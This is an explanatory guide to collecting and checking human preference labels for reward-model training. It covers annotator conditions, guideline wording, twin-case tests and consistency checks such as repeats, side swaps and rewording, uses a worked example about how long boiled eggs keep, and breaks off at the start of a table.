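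These figures may not be typical of annotators in general. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and the respondents included writers and search-quality staff. No one checked the respondents' labels. Wang and colleagues relay a more favourable account from the vendors behind HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI, also one of the largest employers in the union survey, describes its pay as fair and competitive, and Translated says it limits new sign-ups to prevent overwork and excessive competition. Pay also varies widely. The median in the union survey was $15 an hour, while Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 and more for specialists, whose work is still insecure.

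Most evidence that working conditions affect labels comes from related kinds of work. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, cites studies in which strict viewing limits reduced performance and long sessions without breaks made responses more variable. It recommends setting pay from observed completion times and paying more for harder items, because a flat rate per item penalises careful people.

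More time may not be enough, however. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had filled in. Those who spent longer overall were more accurate, although they also changed more labels that were already right. But the average time on an item was 55 seconds whether the person got it right or wrong. The slower people may have been more careful or more skilled, in which case giving everyone another minute would achieve little. Participants corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the annotation rules.

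Tired or hurried annotators do not necessarily disagree more. They may all fall back on the same shortcut, such as choosing the neater answer, which raises agreement but makes the labels worse. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, who are 15 points more likely than usual to choose a given kind of answer. This shifts the average by 3 points, and collecting more labels does not remove the shift. The proposal is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference work. A project can look for the effect by recording the time of each label and comparing choices on similar prompts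 early and late in a session.

The labelling form can also cause disagreement, for instance if it has no option for a tie. So can the way the labelling tool displays answers. In one disputed HelpSteer2 comparison, about two styles of hot pot, one answer used a numbered list and the other used headings marked with hash signs. The second answer looks broken in a tool that shows the raw hash signs, but tidy in one that turns them into headings.

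### What to ask about a disputed pair

Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small trial and checking whether each disagreement comes from the task design, ambiguous guidelines, or a task that really depends on personal judgement. A project can find out by going back to both annotators. It should change one thing at a time and see whether the label changes, since people can't always explain their choices.

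| Step | What to do | What points to a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | After a few days, show the pair again with the answers in the opposite order, without mentioning the dispute | The annotator switches and recognises a misclick or misreading: a slip. A switch she can't explain suggests that she had no preference |
| Check the facts | Ask whether everything in both answers is true and how she knows. Show her the checked facts and let her choose again | She changes her label: missing knowledge |
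| Check the rule | Ask her to put the relevant guideline in her own words. Give both annotators the same interpretation and let them choose again | Their accounts differ, and a shared interpretation ends the dispute: an unclear rule |
| Ask about the choice | Ask what would have to change in the rejected answer for her to prefer it | Both know the facts, apply the same rule and keep their choices for clear reasons: a difference of taste |

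Someone other than the two annotators should check the facts, because both annotators may believe the same falsehood. This check comes before the question about the rule, because an annotator can apply a rule correctly while being wrong about the facts.

Suppose Maria and Tom compared two answers to the egg question. Maria chose A, which says only "About a week", and Tom chose B, which has five friendly sentences, including a tip about writing the date on the shells. A few days later, both see the pair again. If Tom now picks A and realises he had mixed up the two columns, his slip explains the disagreement.

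If both keep their choices, the next step is to check the facts. Both answers give a week, so a mistaken belief about how long eggs keep is unlikely to explain the split. But Maria may have rejected B over its tip because she thinks writing on a shell makes the egg unsafe to eat. If a food-safety reference convinces her otherwise and she switches to B, the cause was missing knowledge.

Maria may instead have no such worry. When asked what "helpful" means in the guidelines, she says an answer should give only what the user asked for, while Tom says it should include anything the user is likely to find useful. The project lead decides that a relevant tip counts in an answer's favour, and Maria switches to B. Because the rule was unclear, other annotators have probably disagreed about it on other pairs, so the lead should look for those pairs before collecting more labels.

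Maria might also accept the ruling and still choose A. She agrees that the tip is useful, but thinks five sentences are too many for a question that three words can answer, and says she would choose B if it were cut to two sentences. Tom likes the friendly tone and doesn't mind the length. Neither has misunderstood anything, so their disagreement is a matter of taste.

Reviewing 50 randomly chosen disputes this way gives each cause's share of disputes to within about 14 percentage points. The project should also run the fact check on some undisputed pairs to catch mistakes that both annotators made.

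## Writing the guidelines and testing their wording

Once the project lead has ruled that a relevant tip counts in an answer's favour, every annotator needs to know. Guidelines record such rulings, preferably before labelling starts. Lambert describes the guidelines that data buyers and vendors agree on as intricate, full of corner cases and priorities. OpenAI and NVIDIA have published large parts of theirs, and they settle some of the same questions in opposite ways.

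### What guidelines have to settle

Criteria often conflict, so annotators need to know which ones take priority. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues ranked instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. When OpenAI collected training labels for InstructGPT, it asked annotators to put helpfulness first. But when it had the model evaluated, it told annotators that for most tasks "being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful".

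The order of the criteria can decide a label. Suppose a user asks for one sentence on how long boiled eggs keep. One answer wrongly says three weeks in a single sentence, while the other correctly says a week but uses two. On a literal reading of NVIDIA's ranking, the wrong answer wins because it follows the instruction, whereas the correct one wins under OpenAI's evaluation rule. Wang and colleagues ask annotators to give the core instructions more weight, and a correct storage time is arguably the core of this request. But two annotators could easily disagree about that, so a project should include such a case among its examples.

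Rankings of criteria also need exceptions. OpenAI told labelers to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or loan applications. Replacing words like "slightly" with numbers doesn't necessarily help. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) paid workers on Amazon's crowdwork platform one cent per comparison to choose which answer better fitted a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071) for helpfulness and verbosity. The equal numbers mean only that both criteria count the same, so workers still have to guess how much extra length one more useful fact can justify.

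Annotators also need to know how serious an error is. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one, and annotators may choose "slightly better" only if the answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. This rule treats a wrong storage time the same as a wrong date in a passing remark about the history of refrigerators. When two answers were untruthful or harmful in different ways, OpenAI asked annotators to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user. "Three weeks" would therefore rank below "two days", since the first could make someone ill and the second would only waste eggs.

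Rules about length are harder to write, because extra detail can be useful or padding. Wang and colleagues tell annotators to penalise irrelevant information and to prefer the shorter of two answers that are otherwise tied. Annotators could still disagree about the original egg pair, so the lead's ruling on tips is needed to settle it. Those who find the tip about dating the shells irrelevant will penalise it, while those who find it relevant won't consider the answers tied.

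Guidelines for refusals have to cover both refusing too much and too little. In the later HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues gave annotators a checkbox for an "unwarranted refusal". They also told them to flag requests for unsafe content and leave them unrated, whatever the user's purpose, even if a novelist wants to know how a hero could improvise a bomb. This spares annotators some difficult judgements, but it would leave a reward model trained only on these labels with many more examples of penalised refusals than rewarded ones. Guidelines for labelling unsafe requests have to list what the model should refuse and describe a good refusal, because annotators also disagree about pairs in which both answers refuse.

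A tie can mean that two answers are equally good or that the annotator didn't look closely. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Wang and colleagues forbade them in HelpSteer2-Preference to stop annotators from avoiding a choice, but added an option for pairs in which neither answer is valid. Their example is a pair that gives 8 pm and 10 pm as the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a single vote for "neither" removed the pair, even if four other annotators had chosen a winner.

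Annotators need a separate "cannot judge" option so that the project can send the pairs they flag to someone qualified. HelpSteer3-Preference annotators outside the coding group flagged tasks that required them to understand non-trivial code, and all annotators flagged tasks that depended on events after July 2024. Gemini's contractors instead had to rate whatever parts they understood.

Finally, annotators need to know what to look up. HelpSteer2-Preference instructs them to search the internet when they are unsure about correctness, but an annotator who is mistakenly sure that boiled eggs keep for three weeks has no reason to search. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has a better rule, which depends on the type of task. Its annotators had to use a search engine for anything that involved checking facts, and had to have code run before judging whether it was correct. They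 could also consult language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. HelpSteer3-Preference annotators could search but not use AI tools.

### One judgement, several scores or a criterion for each pair

On the simplest form, annotators mark only which answer is better overall. Each annotator weighs the criteria in her head, so the developer can't see how she does it. Scoring each criterion separately makes the weighing visible, but somebody has to decide how to combine the scores.

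HelpSteer3-Preference combines the two approaches. Annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and then compared the answers. The scales for complexity and verbosity have no good or bad end, so annotators could record that an answer was long without treating length as a fault. The form also had checkboxes for specific faults, such as incorrect information or a missed requirement. A project can use these to find preferences that break its rules. If the guidelines rank correctness first, an annotator who marks an answer as factually wrong but still prefers it to a correct one has either rejected that ranking or misunderstood it.

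There is little evidence on which approach produces better training data. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on only the helpfulness scores from HelpSteer2 and another on all five scores. The first did slightly better on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better answer, with 93.0% against 92.4%. Both models learned from the same annotators, who had given all five scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether asking for five scores changes people's judgements. In May 2025, the team also said RewardBench was no longer useful for judging the strongest reward models.

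Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends that developers split annotation further, into dimensions such as style, offensiveness and factual accuracy, and choose annotators, instructions and checks to suit each one. He cites earlier work in which labels for separate aspects outperformed overall labels. He acknowledges that somebody would still have to decide how much each dimension counts, although a single overall label implicitly includes such a decision too.

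A third option is to write new criteria for each pair. For the Omni-Reward test set, Jin and colleagues wrote one or more criteria for each comparison, and three team members independently marked which answer was better under each criterion or whether the two were equal. They discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because of disagreement. That left 3,725 pairs, so they must have started with about 6,000 and lost nearly 1,400 to poor criteria. PhD students wrote these criteria for their own test set, and hired annotators might do worse.

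For the egg pair, "gives better advice" would be too vague, since Maria and Tom could still disagree about which answer does so. "Mentions writing the date on the shell" would be too specific, because B would win by definition. "Gives the storage time in as few words as possible" favours A, while "helps someone who boils eggs in batches" favours B, and an annotator could apply either without guessing what the project team wants. But Jin and colleagues told annotators in their guideline to read both answers before writing a criterion, and someone who already prefers an answer can easily choose a criterion that it satisfies. Having one person write the criterion from the prompt alone would avoid this.

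Liu and colleagues had a language model write a guideline for each pair. For the human-labelled part of the data, annotators then edited and checked these guidelines. Using a model to draft them is much faster, but the pairs came from existing datasets that already recorded which answer was preferred. If the model is given that earlier choice, it may write a guideline that justifies the choice, so a project that copies this method should hide the old labels from the model.

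### Testing a rule with twin cases

Annotators can all agree that a rule is clear and still apply it differently. Twin cases, a kind of counterfactual case, reveal this. The designer writes a pair whose label the rule decides, then copies it and changes only the fact the rule depends on. Annotators who understand the rule should give the copy the opposite label.

Worked examples in guidelines often change too many things at once. To illustrate "much better", Wang and colleagues use a prompt that asks for a list with lower-case letters as markers. The losing answer uses capitals and also contains false statements about respiration, so an annotator can't tell whether capitals alone would justify "much better". The guidelines could instead give two versions of the losing answer, one with only the capitals and one with only the false statements, each with its own rating.

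Suppose a project wants to test the rule "A factual error outweighs better style" on the egg pair. In the first twin, the friendly answer B gives the correct storage time for hard-boiled eggs, one week. In the second, B gives three weeks but is otherwise unchanged. Answer A gives one week in both. Each twin comes with a short note from a food-safety reference that includes the correct time, so an annotator who chooses B in both twins can't attribute the second choice to a lack of knowledge. Annotators see the twins several days apart, mixed in with other work.

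In this made-up example, 40 annotators work under the original rule. When B is correct, 28 of them choose it. When B gives three weeks, 16 of those 28 switch to A and 12 stay with B. The lead asks the 12 why. Some thought "factual error" meant an invented event or source, and regarded three weeks as a generous estimate. Others thought four good sentences outweighed one wrong number. The lead therefore rewrites the rule:

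"If one answer contains a wrong fact, number or instruction that the user may act on, choose the other answer, no matter how well the first is written. If both contain such an error, choose the one less likely to cause harm."

The lead gives the new wording to 40 other annotators, because the first group has just discussed the egg pair and would get it right however the rule was worded. The lead should assign all 80 people to the two wordings at random, so that one group isn't more careful than the other.

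| Made-up results | Chose B when it was correct | Of these, switched to A when B was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule, with reference note | 28 of 40 | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Rewritten rule, with reference note | 27 of 40 | 24 of 27 (89%) |
| Rewritten rule, without the note | 29 of 40 | 13 of 29 (45%) |

The rewrite raises the share who switch by 32 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. That is enough to conclude that the new wording works better on this pair, but the lead needs to test it with twins on other subjects before trusting it in general. The third row comes from another 40 annotators, who saw the rewritten rule but no reference note. Most of those who had chosen B stay with it because they don't know how long eggs keep. Rewording the priority rule won't fix that, but requiring annotators to look up storage times might.

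This pair can't test the annotators who chose A in the first twin. Testing them requires a reversed pair, in which A gives three weeks and B gives one.

The designer can also change the prompt and keep both answers the same. To test whether annotators put instructions first, one version of the prompt asks how long eggs keep, and the other also asks for a one-sentence answer. Annotators who preferred the longer answer, B, for the first version should choose the one-sentence answer, A, for the second. The same method can test the HelpSteer2-Preference rule that annotators should prefer an answer that corrects a false premise. One version asks how long boiled eggs keep, and the other asks the same question but assumes that boiled eggs last longer than raw ones. For the second version, annotators should prefer an answer that mentions that boiled eggs spoil sooner, even if they found that remark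 unnecessary for the first.

Annotators may also apply a rewritten rule too broadly. For example, they might start rejecting B over a spelling mistake, even though the rule is about facts. A third version of the egg pair, in which B's only error is a misspelt word, would show whether they do this.

### The pilot cycle

A pilot reveals rules that the lead hasn't thought of and so couldn't test with twin cases. *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026) includes a small pilot as a 15-minute exercise for students at Brandeis University. Groups of three or four spend five minutes writing criteria, three minutes individually rating two answers, and seven minutes comparing their ratings. The prompt is to explain opportunity cost to a high school student in two or three sentences. One answer is longer and formal, and the other is plain and uses the example of spending $15 on lunch.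 Because both keep to the requested length, a group that forgot to write a criterion about the audience will probably notice when it compares ratings.

A project can start with 50 to 100 pairs. The annotators label them alone, and the lead measures their agreement before anyone discusses the pairs, since discussion raises agreement. The annotators then discuss the pairs they disagreed on and work out which disagreements come from the rules. The lead revises those rules, and the annotators relabel the old pairs. They should also label new ones, because on the old pairs they may simply remember what the group decided. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds in which the researcher is available to answer questions, and short sessions to prevent errors from fatigue.

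Higher agreement doesn't prove that the revision worked, because a rule that the longer answer always wins would produce almost perfect agreement but useless labels. The lead should rerun the twin cases after each revision and stop revising when the labels flip as they should and most remaining disputes are about taste.

Commercial projects build the cycle into their contracts. Lambert describes a typical contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers a batch each week for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of those batches. Throughout the InstructGPT project, OpenAI revised instructions that turned out to be confusing or inconsistent, and its researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Such answers belong in the guidelines too, because an annotator who missed the chat would have kept applying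 the old interpretation.

Each label should carry the version number of the guidelines in force when the annotator gave it. When a rule changes, the lead can then find the earlier pairs it affects and send only those back for relabelling, which keeps the cost down. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) lists relabelling under updated guidelines among the usual remedies for substandard data.

### How much wording changes labels

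Survey researchers have long known that small changes in a question's wording can substantially change people's answers. A simple experiment can test this for preference labels. Researchers give each annotator one of two guidelines at random, have all of them label the same pairs, and compare the results. The published evidence on how instructions affect annotators is indirect, and Coyne (2026) still lists this effect among the questions that need empirical work.

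OpenAI reversed its ranking between training and evaluation, but annotators labelled different answers under each ranking, so the change wasn't a good test of the guidelines. Agreement on HelpSteer2 improved after NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, but the team was also removing outliers and annotators at the same time. Liu and colleagues report that their annotation protocol made a measurable difference to their reward models. That protocol combined guidelines for each pair with compulsory searches and other tools, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

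In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators working for the vendor Scale AI on general, scientific and coding tasks mostly rated one response "better" than the other. On the multilingual tasks, handled by the vendor Translated, the combined labels clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation fits well alone, because Scale AI's labels for HelpSteer2-Preference also clustered around a tie, and the coding prompts produced strong preferences despite coming from the same collection as the multilingual ones. Vendors' training could still matter, and may have changed between the two projects, so a buyer has reason to ask for the training materials as well as the guidelines.

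### Whose taste the rules express

Tight rules can raise agreement by making everyone repeat the guideline writer's opinion. If the guidelines state that short answers are better, Tom will label the egg pair as Maria does, but he'll still like the friendly answer, and so will many users. Kraus and Kroll use the study of television violence to warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules stop annotators from using the ordinary understanding that made them worth asking. Zhao asks his students how much shared criteria would reduce the diversity of preferences.

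OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite approaches to whose judgment the labels should reflect. OpenAI wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and it looked for annotators who agreed with its researchers on at least about 75% of test comparisons. Anthropic, in its early work on helpfulness and harmlessness, chose to "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

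Vague rules, however, replace the guideline author's taste with that of the annotators, who for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors. They also leave annotators unsure whose view to give. Coyne points out that an annotator judging whether an answer is harmless may apply company policy, her own values or her community's standards. If annotators choose differently, the combined label represents none of these.

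He replies that whether the objection holds depends on why the developer is asking annotators. They may extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or represent the public with some authority to decide. Rules that impose the developer's taste suit the first purpose but defeat the last. The questions and recommendations below are his, as is the suggested wording for each purpose.

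| Question | Whose judgement to collect | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The developer's, applied by annotators | "Which best fits company policy?" |
| Is a medication dose correct? | That of people who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | The community's | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" |
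| Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | That of a representative sample of the public | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |

This is a good answer for factual questions, because a strict rule about checking storage times doesn't impose anyone's taste. It is less convincing for style, where Coyne lets developers make the final decision partly because they own the product. A developer who wants to please users has a practical reason to find out what they like. The guidelines for the egg pair should therefore be strict about the number of days. Unless the developer has deliberately chosen a house style, the guidelines should leave length to the annotators, and the disagreement between Maria and Tom should be kept in the records.

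A project can also test whether a style rule makes annotators agree more with each other but less with users. It asks a sample of users to compare the pairs the annotators labeled, without guidelines and only where both answers are factually correct. If a new rule raises agreement among annotators from 70% to 85%, but the share of their labels that match the users' majority choice falls from 68% to 60%, the annotators have learned the guideline writer's taste and become worse at predicting what users want.

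## Tests in which the label should stay the same

Twin cases check whether annotators apply a rule when the fact behind it changes. A project also needs to check that annotators give the same label when nothing relevant changes. The easiest way is to show an annotator the same pair of answers again. Swapping the positions of the two answers takes little more effort, but rewording the user's prompt or rewriting an answer in another style takes skilled work.

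These tests don't require anyone to know which answer is better, so they work even on pairs with no right label, such as the one about eggs.

### Showing the same pair again

The labelling tool shows an annotator a pair she has already labelled, without telling her it is a repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, chosen at random. The repeat should come in a different session, or at least 20 items later, so that she doesn't answer from memory. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost.

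If an annotator labels the same pair of answers twice and her label changes, at least one of the two labels didn't record a firm preference. She may have misclicked, guessed or found the answers equally good. She may also have learned something in between, in which case the second label is the better one. A label that stays the same may still be wrong, since someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every time.

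*How Humans Help LLMs* uses repeats to check individual annotators, a method it calls self-consistency monitoring. In its model, an annotator labels some share of her pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest, and the company wants to estimate that share. The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count the matches, but a careful annotator and an expert can disagree for good reasons.

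Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair, and an expert and a careful annotator each choose according to that split. The annotator then matches the expert on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, only eight points more than someone tossing a coin, who matches on 50%. If annotators instead label the same pairs twice, one who always stands by a careful choice matches her own earlier labels 100% of the time, while the coin-tosser still matches on 50%. The number of checks needed to tell the careful annotator from the coin-tosser falls roughly with the square of the gap between their match rates, so repeats need about one-fortieth as many checks as comparisons with the expert.

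The advantage of these tests over an expert's check depends on how much people agree about the pairs. If people split 95 to 5, a careful annotator matches the expert about 90% of the time, and the expert's check works nearly as well. The researchers estimated the effect for four public datasets, using reward models' predictions as a stand-in for how people would split. On three of them, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to tell careful work from careless work reasonably well, even under ideal conditions. Most pairs in the fourth, Skywork, have a clear winner, so the expert would need to inspect far fewer. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, checking a few hundred of them takes so much work that the expert could reasonably do the labelling instead.

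### How much care a repeat rate implies

Suppose an annotator is careful 80% of the time. She always repeats a careful choice and tosses a coin otherwise. If her attention lapses at random moments, both labels are careful on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the repeated pairs, and those always match. On the other 36%, at least one label is a coin toss, so half of them match. Her two labels therefore agree 82% of the time. With c as the share of care, the general formula is

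agreement on repeats = (1 + c²) / 2

*How Humans Help LLMs* uses the formula (1 + c) / 2 when careful choices never change, which gives 90% for the same annotator. The result differs because the formula assumes that if she is careful with a pair once, she will be careful with it again. That would fit someone who skims every long coding question but reads everything else. An observed repeat rate of 82% could therefore mean that she is careful 80% of the time if her attention comes and goes, or only 64% if she neglects particular pairs. Anyone who dismisses annotators because of a repeat rate should calculate both estimates first.

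Agreement rates are imprecise when there are few repeats. With 50 repeats, an agreement rate of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 71% to 93%. Under the first formula, the annotator could be labeling carefully anywhere from 65% to 93% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but the margin is then 17 to 19 points, which is too wide to judge an individual annotator.

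Fifty repeats are still enough to flag annotators who are often careless. Suppose the project lead talks to everyone who changes six or more of the 50 labels. By the first formula, she will talk to about 91% of the annotators who are careful 80% of the time, but only about 3% of those who are careful 95% of the time.

Both calculations assume that careful people make the same choice when they see a comparison again. *How Humans Help LLMs* allows for some exceptions, but argues that a careful annotator should seldom change her choice. The limited evidence suggests otherwise. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, people chose the same side only 68% of the time. Even if they were careful throughout, the formula would estimate their care at 60%.

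A low repeat rate can mean that the annotators are careless or that the responses in each pair are close in quality. To tell which, the lead can include some pairs with an obvious winner among the repeats, since an attentive annotator should rarely change their label on those. For the other repeats, comparing annotators who label the same kind of pair is fairer than expecting each to repeat 100% of their labels.

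*How Humans Help LLMs* also analyzes two ways to pay people based on repeats. One pays a fixed bonus to anyone whose agreement rate is above a threshold, and the other raises pay in proportion to that rate. Both leave the company somewhat worse off than if it could observe directly how carefully people work. Quadrupling the number of repeats cuts this loss to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to about half with the fixed bonus.

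The proof assumes that annotators can raise their agreement only by taking more care. But an annotator could choose the longer answer every time and collect the full bonus. A company that pays for consistency therefore also needs pairs for which it already knows the correct label.

### No attitude, or one made up on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute most of the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases described earlier to what they call non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference is one a person forms during the task from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

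They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, because these contain no information about what the person values. Constructed preferences can still be useful. An annotator who picks A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and a reward model can reasonably learn from it. This no longer holds if her choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first.

The average score gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences, which hardly distinguishes the two, so the researchers relied largely on what the exchange was about. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and 13 of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or a requested piece of work as constructed preferences. They take this pattern as a sign that the categories are meaningful, although they had sorted the cases partly by subject. They acknowledge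 that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

Some non-attitudes could be slips. One annotator scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache 89 once and 15 another time, which a single careless click would explain. Showing the item a third time would help identify slips, because a slip usually leaves two scores close together and one far away. A single slip can't explain the scores of 10, 50 and 100 that one person gave the same greeting.

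The repeats may also have been less alike than they look. People in PRISM scored answers during conversations. One of them thanked the chatbot for its advice on two occasions and scored the same polite reply 100 one time and 50 the other. If the advice was good one time and poor the other, both scores could be sincere. A project that repeats a pair should show the annotator everything they saw the first time, including any earlier turns.

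In a broader count of PRISM scores, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 comparisons (20%), but only 65 of those 136 involved identical answers. In the other 71, the person had scored different answers to the same or nearly the same prompt, and may have had good reason for the difference.

### Exchanging the sides

The labelling tool can randomly assign the two answers to left and right from the start, which takes almost no effort. The lead then counts how often annotators choose the left one. Since the better answer is equally likely to be on either side, the share should be close to half. If the left answer wins 560 of 1,000 labels, the six-point excess is well outside the three-point margin of error. An excess of that size would arise if 12% of labels went to the left regardless of the answers and the other 88% split evenly.

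An overall count can miss individual habits, because one annotator's preference for the left may cancel out another's for the right. To find these habits, the lead shows annotators some pairs again, some with the sides unchanged and others with the sides swapped. The figures below are for imaginary annotators who treat a given pair the same way each time they see it.

| Annotator | Same answer chosen, sides unchanged | Same answer chosen, sides exchanged |
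|---|---|---|
| Has a firm preference on every pair | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin on one pair in five | 90% | 90% |
| Picks the left answer on one pair in five | 100% | 80% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

An annotator who clicks left out of habit on one pair in five would still get a perfect consistency score if the pairs were repeated with the responses in the same positions. Comparing that score with her consistency when the positions are swapped reveals the habit.

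When an annotator changes her label after the answers are swapped, Ghafouri and colleagues mainly interpret the change as a sign that she was saving effort. They also mention anchoring, in which the first thing a person reads sets the standard for the next. Someone who has just read "About a week" may find the five-sentence answer about eggs padded, while someone who reads the long answer first may find the short one curt. An annotator can therefore read both answers attentively and still change her label, but her preference must be weak, and a tie would describe it better.

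An annotator's habit of favouring one side does limited damage when answers are placed at random. The reward model's input doesn't include an answer's position on the screen, so the affected labels only add noise and narrow the gaps between scores. The damage is much worse if the tool always puts a new model's answers on the left. Annotators who favour the left will then make the new model look better than it is, and the reward model will learn to reward whatever is typical of the new model's answers. Projects should randomise the sides even if they never test annotators for this habit.

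This test leaves the annotator's choice alone, unlike experiments in which researchers secretly swap a choice she has already made.

### Rewording the prompt

A rewording should ask for the same thing in different words. For the egg pair, the designer could replace "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge?" with "How long can I store hard-boiled eggs in the fridge?" and leave both answers unchanged. "How many days do hard-boiled eggs last?" would be a poor choice because it asks for a number, which gives annotators a reason to prefer the short answer.

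The designer can also reword the question annotators answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but they reject changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" because that adds a second criterion.

They recommend writing such variants for 10% to 15% of items. If different annotators see each version, the test needs no additional labels, but it can't separate the effect of the wording from differences between people unless the groups are large. Having the same annotator label both versions a few days apart solves this but costs more. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a skilled person could develop 1,000 variants in two to four hours. That is at most about 14 seconds each, which seems far too little time to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

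The best evidence on rewording comes from the harm ratings in PluriHarms. The 16.7% rate of large gaps between equivalent prompts, reported earlier, combines three pairs with very different results:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% of 100 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% of 90 |
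| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% of 91 |

On the reactor prompts, the wording shifted annotators' scores in the same direction. The version about ignoring alarms scored 15 points higher on average than the one about maximising power, and adding annotators would not remove that difference. The average scores for the security prompts were nearly equal, so the large individual changes must have gone in both directions. Averaging over many annotators would remove most of that noise.

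However, the security prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other asks for detailed steps. When Ghafouri and colleagues compare two prompts about self-injury, they treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower score. By the same reasoning, annotators could justifiably have scored the first security prompt lower. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a second opinion would have strengthened the result.

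PluriHarms also has no repeats with identical wording, which would show how much the same people's scores change anyway, so some of the 16.7% is probably ordinary inconsistency. A project can measure this inconsistency by giving some annotators the original prompt twice and others the original and the rewording, then attributing only the extra changes in the second group to the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried two rewordings in their own small survey. The average score shifted by 17.7 points across the two, and two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave clearly inconsistent scores.

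Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain all of these inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and the subject. The first reason is weak, because someone who reads four out of five items carefully will pass most attention checks. The second is stronger, because random clicks would produce large gaps about as often on the Goldman Sachs prompts as on the technical ones, but the actual rates were 5% and more than 22%, respectively. However, people may pay less attention to technical prompts, or lack the knowledge to judge them, as in the reactor case discussed earlier.

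Rewording a prompt probably affects preference labels less than harm scores. More alarming wording raises a harm score directly, but in a comparison the annotator reads both answers against the same prompt, so much of the effect should cancel out. It won't cancel if one answer complies and the other refuses, because an alarming prompt makes the refusal look better. A project with a small budget for rewording would do better to spend it on those pairs.

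### Rewriting only the style

The test designer rewrites one answer in another style without changing its facts, then checks whether the annotator still makes the same choice. A five-sentence answer about eggs might become a bulleted list. If an annotator who preferred the other, shorter answer now prefers the list, the new formatting was enough to change her label.

If the guidelines leave style to annotators, an annotator who changes her label after an answer is restyled may be expressing a preference rather than making a mistake. The label should stay the same when the guidelines give priority to something the rewrite didn't change. For example, an annotator who rejected an answer because it said eggs keep for three weeks should still reject it when the same claim appears in a list.

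It is difficult to change only one feature of an answer. A language model asked to turn an answer into a list may also repair a clumsy sentence or drop a caveat, and annotators who compare the list with the original may be responding to those changes. A method called RATE deals with this by rewriting twice. The model first adds the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. Annotators compare only the two rewrites. Both have the model's usual vocabulary and polish, so the effects of these mostly cancel out. The second rewrite can still introduce other changes, so someone should check that the facts in the two versions match.

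Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to compare people with reward models. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers and took the majority of three human judgements per pair as the human preference. Crowd annotators judged every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions were about language-processing research. They then scored the same kind of pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

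| Feature added | Reward models preferred the answer with more of it | People preferred it | Agreement among the three people |
|---|---|---|---|
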